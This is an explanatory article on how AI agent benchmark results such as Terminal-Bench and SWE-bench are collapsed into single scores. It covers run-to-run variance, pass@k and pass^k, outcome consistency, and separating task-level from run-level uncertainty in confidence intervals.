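# Score distributions, difficulty breakdowns and full trajectory grading as alternatives to single-number AI benchmark results

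## How a benchmark result becomes one number, and what is lost

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of problems that testers give to a system to measure what it can do. The public usually sees the result as one percentage, the share of problems the system solved. Many benchmarks now test agents, which are language models that work on a problem for minutes or hours, running commands, reading the output and changing their approach. For an agent, the percentage leaves out much that a user or developer would want to know. Testers can report more of this by publishing the spread of results across repeated attempts and across problems, breaking results down by difficulty, or grading the whole course of an agent's work as well as its outcome. Following one result from a single problem to the published figure is the easiest way to see what each of these methods restores.

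### From a task to a headline figure

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of work at the command line, the text window through which programmers control a computer. Version 4.0, released in August 2026, has 66 tasks in fields ranging from security to machine learning. A *task*, known in the testing literature as an item, is one problem with its starting conditions and success criterion. Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, stores each task as a folder containing an instruction, an environment (in effect a sealed-off computer with the necessary files) and a test script.

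An *agent* then attempts the task. An agent is a language model together with its *scaffold*, the prompts, tools and control code that let the model act over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests both, and the scaffold can change the score considerably. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, and at 78.2% in Terminus 2, a scaffold from the benchmark's makers. Headlines often omit the scaffold. *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, a page by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, sums up the standings with model names and one score each: Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%.

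A *run* (also called a trial, sample or rollout) is one attempt by an agent at one task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 a run may last up to eight hours. Its full record, the *trajectory*, contains the messages, the model's reasoning, the tool calls, the environment's responses and the final result. When the agent stops, a *grader* scores the run. The grader can be a person, a program or another language model (an "LLM judge"). On Terminal-Bench it is a test script that gives a pass or fail based only on the final state of the environment. Snorkel AI, a company that supports the benchmark, says the tests in version 2.0 ignore the commands and intermediate steps that led to that state.

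Because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, the standard Terminal-Bench command sets five runs at every task. The rest is averaging. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if run j at task i passes and 0 if it fails. With n tasks and k runs at each,

score = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (1/k) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ].

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that Anthropic's model Opus 5.5, in the scaffold Claude Code, passed 64.8% of its runs, with a margin of 3.1 points either way for variation between runs. With 66 tasks and five runs each, that works out at 214 passes in 330 runs. This share is the *pass rate*. The average over the five runs at one task estimates the agent's *success probability* on that task, which is the chance that it completes the task in one run.

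### What the averaging discards

The formula compresses the evidence in three steps. It reduces a long trajectory to one bit, the 0 or 1 of xᵢⱼ, then combines the many runs at each task into one figure, and then averages those figures across tasks.

A benchmark loses the most information when it reduces a whole trajectory to pass or fail. The GitHub user simonw (2026), in *Terminal Bench 2.0*, analysed 10,947 published runs by 27 agents on an earlier version of the benchmark. Nearly all runs failed on two of the tasks. On make-doom-for-mips, which asks for the video game Doom compiled for a different kind of processor, none of 123 runs passed, and 109 hit the time limit. On sam-cell-seg, only three of 123 runs passed, but 117 finished and failed the tests. A developer would respond to the first result by asking whether the agents needed more time, and to the second by looking for whatever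 they kept getting wrong. The average score doesn't show this difference, because both tasks have pass rates at or near zero.

Some zeros come from errors in the grading. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. One of them, query-optimize, asked agents for a PostgreSQL database query, but its tests were written for the output of a different system, Spark SQL. Anthropic describes a subtler case from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution did, but the grader marked it as a failure.

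Models with similar pass rates can also differ greatly in cost and in how they work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Snorkel AI lists two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, at 58.2%, but the full set of runs cost about $3,300 with Astra and about $600 with Sol. On version 3.0, Terminal-Bench reported GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.4% and Anthropic's Fable 5 at 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions than Fable 5 but used about half as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, which providers charge for). Evaluators can recover such differences only by grading the trajectory itself, including how the agent planned, whether it recovered from its mistakes and what it spent.

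Averaging over runs hides how much the scores varied from run to run. One agent in simonw's data, CodeBrain-1 with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, ran all 89 tasks five times and scored between 67.4% and 74.2%. Compared with the other agents' averages, it would have ranked fifth of 27 on its best run and ninth on its worst. A reader who sees the distribution of results, or at least its width, can judge how seriously to take a gap of two or three points between agents.

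Averaging over tasks hides which tasks an agent solves. In the same data, an agent called Droid, running GPT-5.3-Codex, led the table at 77.3%, and one called Judy, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 72.6%. Droid passed regex-chess in every run and qemu-alpine-ssh in none, while Judy did the reverse. A high-ranked agent can also fail tasks that look easier. Per-task results on Harbor's site show that Codex with GPT-5.5, the leader on version 2.1, failed configure-git-webserver in all five runs. Terminus 2 with Opus 4.7, twelfth of the 13 agents on that leaderboard, solved it in all five.

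The usual remedy is to report results by *difficulty level*, grouping tasks that are about equally hard. This would show whether an agent that scored 70% passed the easy tasks and failed the hard ones, or had a less expected pattern of results. It might not distinguish Droid from Judy, since two tasks can be equally hard overall and still suit different agents. To tell them apart, a reader needs a breakdown by subject or skill, or the full table of results for each task.

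### Two agents at 50%

Two agents with the same score can differ in ways that matter to someone choosing between them. In an invented example, agents A and B both average 50% on the same ten tasks. A solves the same five tasks on every run and fails the other five, while B has an even chance of solving each task on each run.

A is the better choice for a user who wants to hand over work without checking the results, provided the user knows which five tasks A can do. The user can give those to A and the rest to a person or another system. B can't be trusted with any task unsupervised, because half of its results will be wrong and the user can't tell from the task which half.

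Now suppose that results are easy to check, as they are when a programmer already has tests that a repair must pass. The user can run the agent again whenever a result fails, so B becomes the better choice. It has a seven in eight chance of solving any given task within three attempts, while A would still fail the same five tasks after a hundred. The developers of the two agents also have different problems to solve. A lacks something specific, which examining those five tasks might reveal, while B can evidently do every task in the set but needs to become more consistent.

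Readers cannot tell A from B by the headline figure, and more testing does not help if testers report only the average. In a single pass through the ten tasks, A gets exactly five successes. B gets five about one time in four, and between three and seven about nine times in ten, so it can easily look like A. A hundred passes would only show more precisely that both average 50%. The difference becomes visible only when testers repeat the runs and either report the results task by task or use a measure that is sensitive to repetition, such as pass@k (the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks) or pass^k (the probability that all k succeed, averaged the same way).

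Real agents are mixtures of A and B. In Harbor's per-task results, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 solved the task bn-fit-modify in all five runs, configure-git-webserver in three and cancel-async-tasks in none. The proportions of the mixture differ from agent to agent. Microsoft's *Bug Fixing*, a leaderboard for repairs to the code of its business software, partly shows this by reporting pass^5 beside the mean. With GitHub Copilot as the scaffold, Opus 4.6 had a slightly higher mean than the newer Opus 4.7 (66.9% against 65.9%, with overlapping margins of error) but a lower pass^5 (45.5% against 50.5%). The leaderboard gives no margin of error for pass^5, so luck may account for part of that five-point gap. But both pass^5 figures are far below the means, so a prospective user can trust the agent to fix only about half of these bugs every time.

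### The 2023 argument in *Science*

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) made the general case against aggregate scores in a policy article, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, before agents were commonly tested. They argued that an aggregate score makes it hard to predict how a system will perform in a particular situation, and that researchers rarely release the results for individual test cases, which others need to break the aggregate down.

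Burnell and colleagues' leading example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A later breakdown showed that it misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. The researchers add that the same system would score much higher if it were tested only on light-skinned faces. A score therefore depends as much on the choice of test cases as on the system. Similarly, the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench reported that Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on the harder version 3.0.

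Averaging also involves value judgements that few people notice they are making. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, combined results into an overall score. A plain average of this kind gives a task about understanding sports the same weight as one about causal reasoning. That weighting may be defensible, but Burnell and colleagues observe that researchers seldom explain such choices or consider them carefully.

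Two of their other cases concern systems with excellent aggregate scores. One image classifier recognised ships and horses by the background, or by watermarks naming the picture's source, and would have been useless without them. An AI system for breast cancer screening outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had found, and the researchers could not easily explain why. Knowing about these misses is useful to a hospital because it suggests that people and the system should screen together, which a comparison of overall accuracy would not have shown.

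The article ends in four recommendations:

- Report performance broken down by the features of a problem that are likely, or known, to affect it, and explain every decision to aggregate.
- Build benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and label each test case with them.
- Publish every recorded result for each system on each test case, including response times and full or partial traces where they exist.
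- Publish the test cases' labels and other details, so that outsiders can run analyses of their own.

The recommendation to publish every result is the most important, because outsiders can add labels later but cannot recover unreleased results. Burnell and colleagues cite a finding that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. That figure comes from a 2018 analysis, so it describes reporting practices before the field tested agents on any scale.

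They acknowledge the drawbacks. Labelling test cases is laborious, and deciding which features matter takes expertise. Splitting results into small groups also invites false discoveries, because some group will look unusual by chance. They recommend using large and varied sets of test cases, correcting for the number of comparisons, and naming the important features in advance where possible. Their evidence is a handful of striking cases, mostly from image recognition, which show that a good aggregate score can conceal a serious failure but not how often that happens.

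Single numbers became standard anyway because they allow comparison at a glance and suit a research culture of leaderboards, prizes and short conference papers. Inaccurate scores can also rank systems in much the same order as accurate ones would. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that repairing those 28 faulty Terminal-Bench tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left their ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order.

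## How much results change when the same test is repeated

Testers can remove some of the variation between an agent's runs on the same task if they know where it comes from. They also need to know how large the variation is, because it may account for all of a small lead on a leaderboard.

### Why two runs differ

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoder picks one, usually by a random draw. A higher *temperature* setting gives unlikely tokens a greater chance of being picked, and at 0 the decoder always picks the most probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains why the draw matters more for agents than for chatbots. A different token may only change the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change the search query or file name that an agent passes to a tool. The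 tool then returns something different, which the model reads at its next step, so two runs of the same test continue with different information.

Rounding can make repeated runs differ even at temperature 0, which should make them identical. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A graphics chip that repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times returns exactly the same numbers, so Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that runs differ mainly because the chip's parallel parts finish in an unpredictable order.

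The order of the additions changes with other people's traffic. A server handles many requests in one batch, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is. The resulting differences are tiny, but *LLM-42* (2026) describes how they spread from layer to layer and from token to token until the model eventually writes something different. Software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size removes this source of variation, and the programs that serve models have begun to adopt it, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). Hydari and Iqbal note that when someone else manages the service, testers usually cannot remove the variation by fixing the *seed*, the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws.

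Other variation comes from outside the model. Web pages and databases change between runs, connections time out, and a simulated customer may phrase a request differently. A benchmark can avoid much of this by sealing off the environment, but computing resources can still affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and the fewest resources. The makers of Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed Anthropic's method to choose limits on time, processors and memory that would not affect the scores, and they report fewer timeouts than in version 3.0. An LLM judge also adds variation, since it may mark the same work differently on a second reading.

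### Ten rounds of the same benchmark

This problem appeared earlier in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error and changing the random seed can change how well the trained network performs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2018) reported difficulty reproducing the baseline results against which new methods were compared. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer et al., 2021) showed that as benchmarks became more expensive, researchers had begun judging methods on a few runs per task. Agents based on language models are also expensive to test, and most papers report a single run per task.

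Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured what a single run per task leaves out. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests decide whether it has. They chose three models with public weights, all weaker than the leading models of late 2026:

- Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model
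- DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for programming
- Devstral-2, a larger programming model from the French company Mistral

The researchers ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one the model's developers recommend, which made 12 configurations. They ran ten rounds of each configuration, attempting every task once per round, and collected 60,000 trajectories. The table gives the mean score over the ten rounds, in per cent, and the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical round fell from the mean.

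| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, scored 21.4% in one round and 26.4% in another, so a team that tested it once could have published either figure. A gain of two or three points reported from one round may therefore be due to chance.

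Setting the temperature to 0 did not make results more repeatable. The standard deviation fell in none of the six pairs and rose in four, though ten rounds are too few to show that the rises were real. DeepSWE-preview also scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 in one scaffold and 15 points lower in the other. Forcing temperature 0 may therefore fail to make results more repeatable, and testers may end up measuring a worse agent than the one people use.

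More rounds do help. The number a comparison needs depends on the standard deviation σ and on the difference Δ that the tester wants to detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate

rounds per agent = 2 × [ (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ ]².

At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 rounds of each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. A ten-point difference would show in a single round. The formula covers only the noise from repeating the same 500 tasks. Standard errors address how well a score would carry over to other tasks.

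The trajectories diverged early. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature 0, the task was to add a method to the Paginator class in the web framework Django. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, after which it planned to search for the class in one run and to check the Django source code in the other. The first command in one run searched a single file, which led to a patch in the wrong place that broke the program. The first command in the other run searched a whole directory, which led to a correct fix.

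The example shows how a small early difference in wording can decide a result, but not how often this happens, and most such differences are presumably harmless. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, because a difference has more steps in which to grow, but they leave testing this to future work.

On other benchmarks, scores have varied both more and less between repeated runs. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 rounds of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of tool use, scored from 57.9% to 76.8%. LiveMCPBench has only 95 tasks, so each changed outcome moves the score by more than a point. Its LLM judge also writes new marking criteria for every round. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) describes a steadier benchmark. Over three complete rounds, the standard deviation was 1.21 points with GPT-5.4 and 0.70 with Kimi 2.6, and the ranking of the models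 never changed. When the LLM judge graded one fixed set of trajectories three times, its scores had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three rounds give only a rough estimate, but the grader seems to have contributed about as much noise on this benchmark as everything else combined.

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, points out that two rounds can have almost the same total score but different results on many individual tasks, because gains and losses cancel out.

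### Solved at least once, or solved every time

The measures pass@k and pass^k expose such disagreements. Chen, Tworek and colleagues popularised pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), and Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Suppose that an agent has made m runs at each of n tasks and has succeeded cᵢ times at task i. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The usual estimators are

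pass@k = (1/n) Σᵢ [ 1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k) ]

pass^k = (1/n) Σᵢ [ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k) ].

For an agent that made m runs, pass@k is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain at least one success, and pass^k is the share in which all k runs succeed.

Suppose a task has 7 successes in 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of those runs. All three runs failed in only one of these selections, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.992. All three succeeded in 35 of them, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.292.

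A quicker method would treat 0.7 as the true success probability and compute 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 and 0.7³ = 0.343. On average this makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high, because the observed rates are estimates, and raising an estimate to a power magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. The counting formulas, which require that k not exceed m, are unbiased. If the agent's true success probability is p and the runs are independent, any given set of k runs all succeed with probability pᵏ, and averaging over every possible set leaves that expectation unchanged.

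The two invented agents both average 50% on ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same five, so its pass@k and pass^k are both 50% for any k. Agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task, so its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%. At k = 5, those figures become 96.9% and 3.1%. At k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary average. Since pass@k can only rise with k and pass^k can only fall, neither figure means much unless the tester also states k.

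DeepSWE-preview, run in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, falls between A and B. Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% (tasks solved at least once in five attempts) and a pass^5 of 15.5% (tasks solved in all five). Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 gained the most from retrying, rising 24.9 points from 35.4% to about 60%. The same model scored higher than that in nano-agent with one attempt.

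Two newer results fall on either side of the earlier ones. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet model attempted each of 87 tasks five times. It solved 24 at least once and only 12 every time. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, set to low reasoning effort, made five runs at each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. It solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. The last column of the table divides pass^5 by pass@5, which gives the share of tasks solved at least once that the agent solved every time.

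| Agent | Mean | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass^5 ÷ pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Invented agent B | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% | 3% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 29% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 64% |
| Sonnet, 87 tasks | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 OSWorld tasks | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 95% |

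The rows can't be used to rank the agents because the benchmarks differ. But an agent's mean score is a poor guide to its consistency. Sonnet had the lowest mean of the six but repeated its successes more reliably than DeepSWE-preview.

### What makes computer-use agents inconsistent

Agent S3, an earlier scaffold running GPT-5, was much less consistent than Astra on OSWorld. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* that Agent S3 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. To find out why, they changed one possible cause at a time and measured the effect on pass^3.

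Removing the model's randomness had mixed effects. The researchers ran three small open models at temperature 0 with software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. Pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL. For all three models, pass^3 was still far below the average success rate on a single run, so something other than random draws was varying. Small changes in the environment are one possible cause. When the researchers made purely cosmetic changes to the desktop, pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's drop was smaller and could have been chance, and Kimi 2.5 hardly changed.

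Clearer instructions helped more. The researchers rewrote each task to spell out what its scoring script would check, and pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi. Some of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from the benchmark. If a vague request has two reasonable readings and the script accepts only one, an agent whose reading varies between runs will pass some and fail others. However, the rewriting gave agents information that a real user might not write down, and it also raised the agents' average scores.

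The researchers then tested the effect of planning, keeping the clearer instructions. They turned each agent's earlier runs at a task into a plan, gave the agent that plan, and refined it once. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. Variation in strategy seems to explain part of the inconsistency in some models. But the researchers knew which of the earlier runs had succeeded, and an agent in real use would often have to guess.

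### Outcome consistency and the Princeton study

Since pass^k falls whenever an agent becomes less capable, it mixes consistency with ability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted a measure of consistency alone. If p is the share of runs at a task that succeed, their *outcome consistency* is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)².

The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is at most ¼. The formula divides the variance by that maximum and subtracts the result from 1. A task that an agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes half the time scores 0. The task with 7 successes in 10 scores only 0.16. Agent A scores 1. Agent B would score close to 0 after many runs, but its expected score after five runs at each task is 0.2, because a short series of coin flips often comes out uneven. Scores based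 on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

The formula in the preprint was wrong. It used a version of the variance meant for small samples, so every task with mixed outcomes scored 0. Four readers spotted the error. The corrected scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 0.55 to 0.87, replacing the 30% to 75% range the team had publicised earlier.

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in the study. The others include whether an agent uses similar steps and resources each time, whether it copes with faults and rephrased instructions, whether its stated confidence matches its success, and how much harm its errors do. The researchers average most of these into an overall reliability score but report safety separately, because an average would hide a rare disaster.

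They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study predates the GPT-6 models. Each model ran five times on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models do not offer the setting.

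Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

The comparison with accuracy needs care because the two scales behave differently. An agent that fails nearly every task has high outcome consistency. The least accurate agent on Princeton's tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15, at 0.80. Most models also score near the maximum for coping with faults, so the overall score has less room to rise than accuracy. However, the four most accurate agents have the four highest outcome consistency scores, which suggests that accuracy and consistency go together at the top of the table.

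The researchers acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they used only one scaffold for each. They also note that testing at temperature 0 may make an agent look better than it would at the higher setting it needs for its best accuracy. In *New Paper*, a blog post on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress may not be slow. Extending the trend in their data in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years. They doubt progress will be linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

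A more basic objection is that reliability measures are redundant. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so developers could pursue accuracy alone and consistency would follow. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only as accuracy approaches 100%. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models are nearly perfect, two with equal accuracy can still differ as much as agents A and B. In the blog post, the researchers say that for high-stakes autonomous work, unpredictable failures stop mattering at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

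GPT-6 Astra's results on OSWorld give the objection some support. Its outcome consistency on those 50 tasks works out at 0.97, although its accuracy was 87%, so a strong model can become consistent long before it solves every task. But this is one model on a small set of tasks. With a faster interface to the same computer, it solved 40 tasks every time instead of 42 and was inconsistent on five instead of two.

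## Separating run-to-run noise from differences between tasks

Repeating a benchmark shows how much an agent's score varies on the same tasks, but most readers want to know how well the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. The score is a less certain guide to that, because a different set of tasks could have suited the agent better or worse. Testers can calculate both uncertainties from one table of results if they record which task each run belongs to.

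### The variance of a mean pass rate

Suppose that an agent makes N runs at each of M tasks, and let pᵢ be its success probability on task i. A single run passes or fails, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and averaging N independent runs divides that by N. Averaging over the M tasks then divides the mean variance by M. If the *within-task variance* is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), repeated rounds of the same benchmark give scores with a variance of

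within-task variance / (N × M).

Now suppose that the makers drew the M tasks at random from a large population of similar tasks. Even a tester who knew every pᵢ exactly would get a different average from a different draw. The *between-task variance* is the variance of pᵢ across that population, and averaging over M tasks divides it by M as well. By the law of total variance, the two contributions add up:

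variance of the score = (between-task variance + within-task variance / N) / M.

The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, roughly how far a typical score falls from the agent's true average over the population. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the method is sound, 95% of such intervals contain the true average.

Running each task more times shrinks only the within-task part of the formula, while adding tasks shrinks both parts. The table shows the effect for 50 tasks with a between-task variance of 0.12 and a within-task variance of 0.10.

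| Runs per task | Standard error for these 50 tasks | Standard error for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.053 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.049 |

Running each task five times instead of once cuts the standard error of the estimated score on similar tasks from 6.6 percentage points to 5.3, and no number of runs would bring it below 4.9. Running a hundred tasks once each would bring it to 4.7.

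For pass-or-fail results, the variance between tasks and the average variance within tasks add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the agent's average success probability. The invented agents A and B both average 50%, so each has a total variance of 0.25. A always passes five tasks and always fails the other five, so all of its variance is between tasks, while all of B's is within tasks. With one run on each of ten tasks, both agents' average scores have a standard error of 0.158 as estimates of their success rates on similar tasks. Running each task five times reduces B's standard error to 0.071 but leaves A's unchanged.

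Testers can calculate the standard error without knowing the true probabilities by dividing the standard deviation of the M tasks' observed pass rates by √M. The result includes both run-to-run noise and differences between tasks. To separate the two, testers need at least two runs per task so they can estimate how much of the variance in the observed rates comes from run-to-run noise and subtract it.

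A common mistake is to treat all N × M runs as separate tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated an agent with 20 runs at each of 20 tasks, drawing its success probability on each task uniformly between 0 and 1. Grouping the runs by task and pooling all 400 gave the same average, 48.25%, but the standard error was 0.073 when grouped and 0.025 when pooled, about a third as large. Adding more runs per task would keep shrinking the pooled standard error, even though the evidence would still come from only 20 tasks.

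Lowering the temperature reduces run-to-run noise but can increase the variance between tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The between-task variance is 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples to 1/4, which more runs cannot reduce. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern in real results from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance came from run-to-run noise at temperature 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

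### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The two columns of standard errors in the table measure uncertainty about two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all the potential questions similar to them. The same average can estimate both, but each needs a separate interval.

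Evaluators often calculate one interval from the spread of all the results without saying whether it is for benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. NIST's overview of the publication, *New Report*, explains that this interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it counts differences between questions as uncertainty, even though the questions are fixed. The interval is valid for generalized accuracy, although more trials per question would narrow it. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a developer checking whether an update has broken anything in a fixed set of tests, but a company choosing an agent for its own work needs generalized accuracy.

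Published margins of error sometimes cover only run-to-run noise, even though readers may use them to judge how a model would do on other tasks. Wang objects that the paper introducing Terminal-Bench based its confidence intervals on run-to-run noise alone. Snorkel AI's 3.1-point margin for Opus 5.5's score of 64.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 also covers only that noise. If that is a 95% margin, it implies a within-task variance of about 0.08 and a between-task variance of about 0.15. The margin would then be nearly 10 points if the score were used to estimate performance on other tasks like these 66.

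Keller and colleagues recommend a *generalized linear mixed model*, a method that is well established in other fields but that AI evaluators seldom use. In its simplest form, it sets

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = ability of the system − difficulty of the question,

where p is the chance of a correct answer. It treats the difficulties as random draws from one distribution, usually a bell curve, which is how it allows for questions outside the benchmark. The researchers fitted such models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simpler methods, with similar estimates of the accuracy itself. The gain depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties, and NIST claims it only for models that suit the data. The fitted model gives evaluators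 some ways to check this. It also yields difficulty estimates for individual questions and separates the two kinds of variance.

Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, show why this separation is useful. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether arguments are logically valid. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both. On Penguins, however, they answered each question more consistently than on Formal Fallacies, and their success varied more from question to question. Penguins is thus closer to agent A's pattern, and Formal Fallacies is closer to agent B's. Repeating the runs would narrow the interval more for Formal Fallacies than for Penguins.

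### Tasks that come in groups

The variance formula assumes the tasks are independent draws, but many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage, one question in many languages, or several bugs from one software project. A system that does well on one task in a group will often do well on the others, so another question about the same passage adds less information than a question about a new passage.

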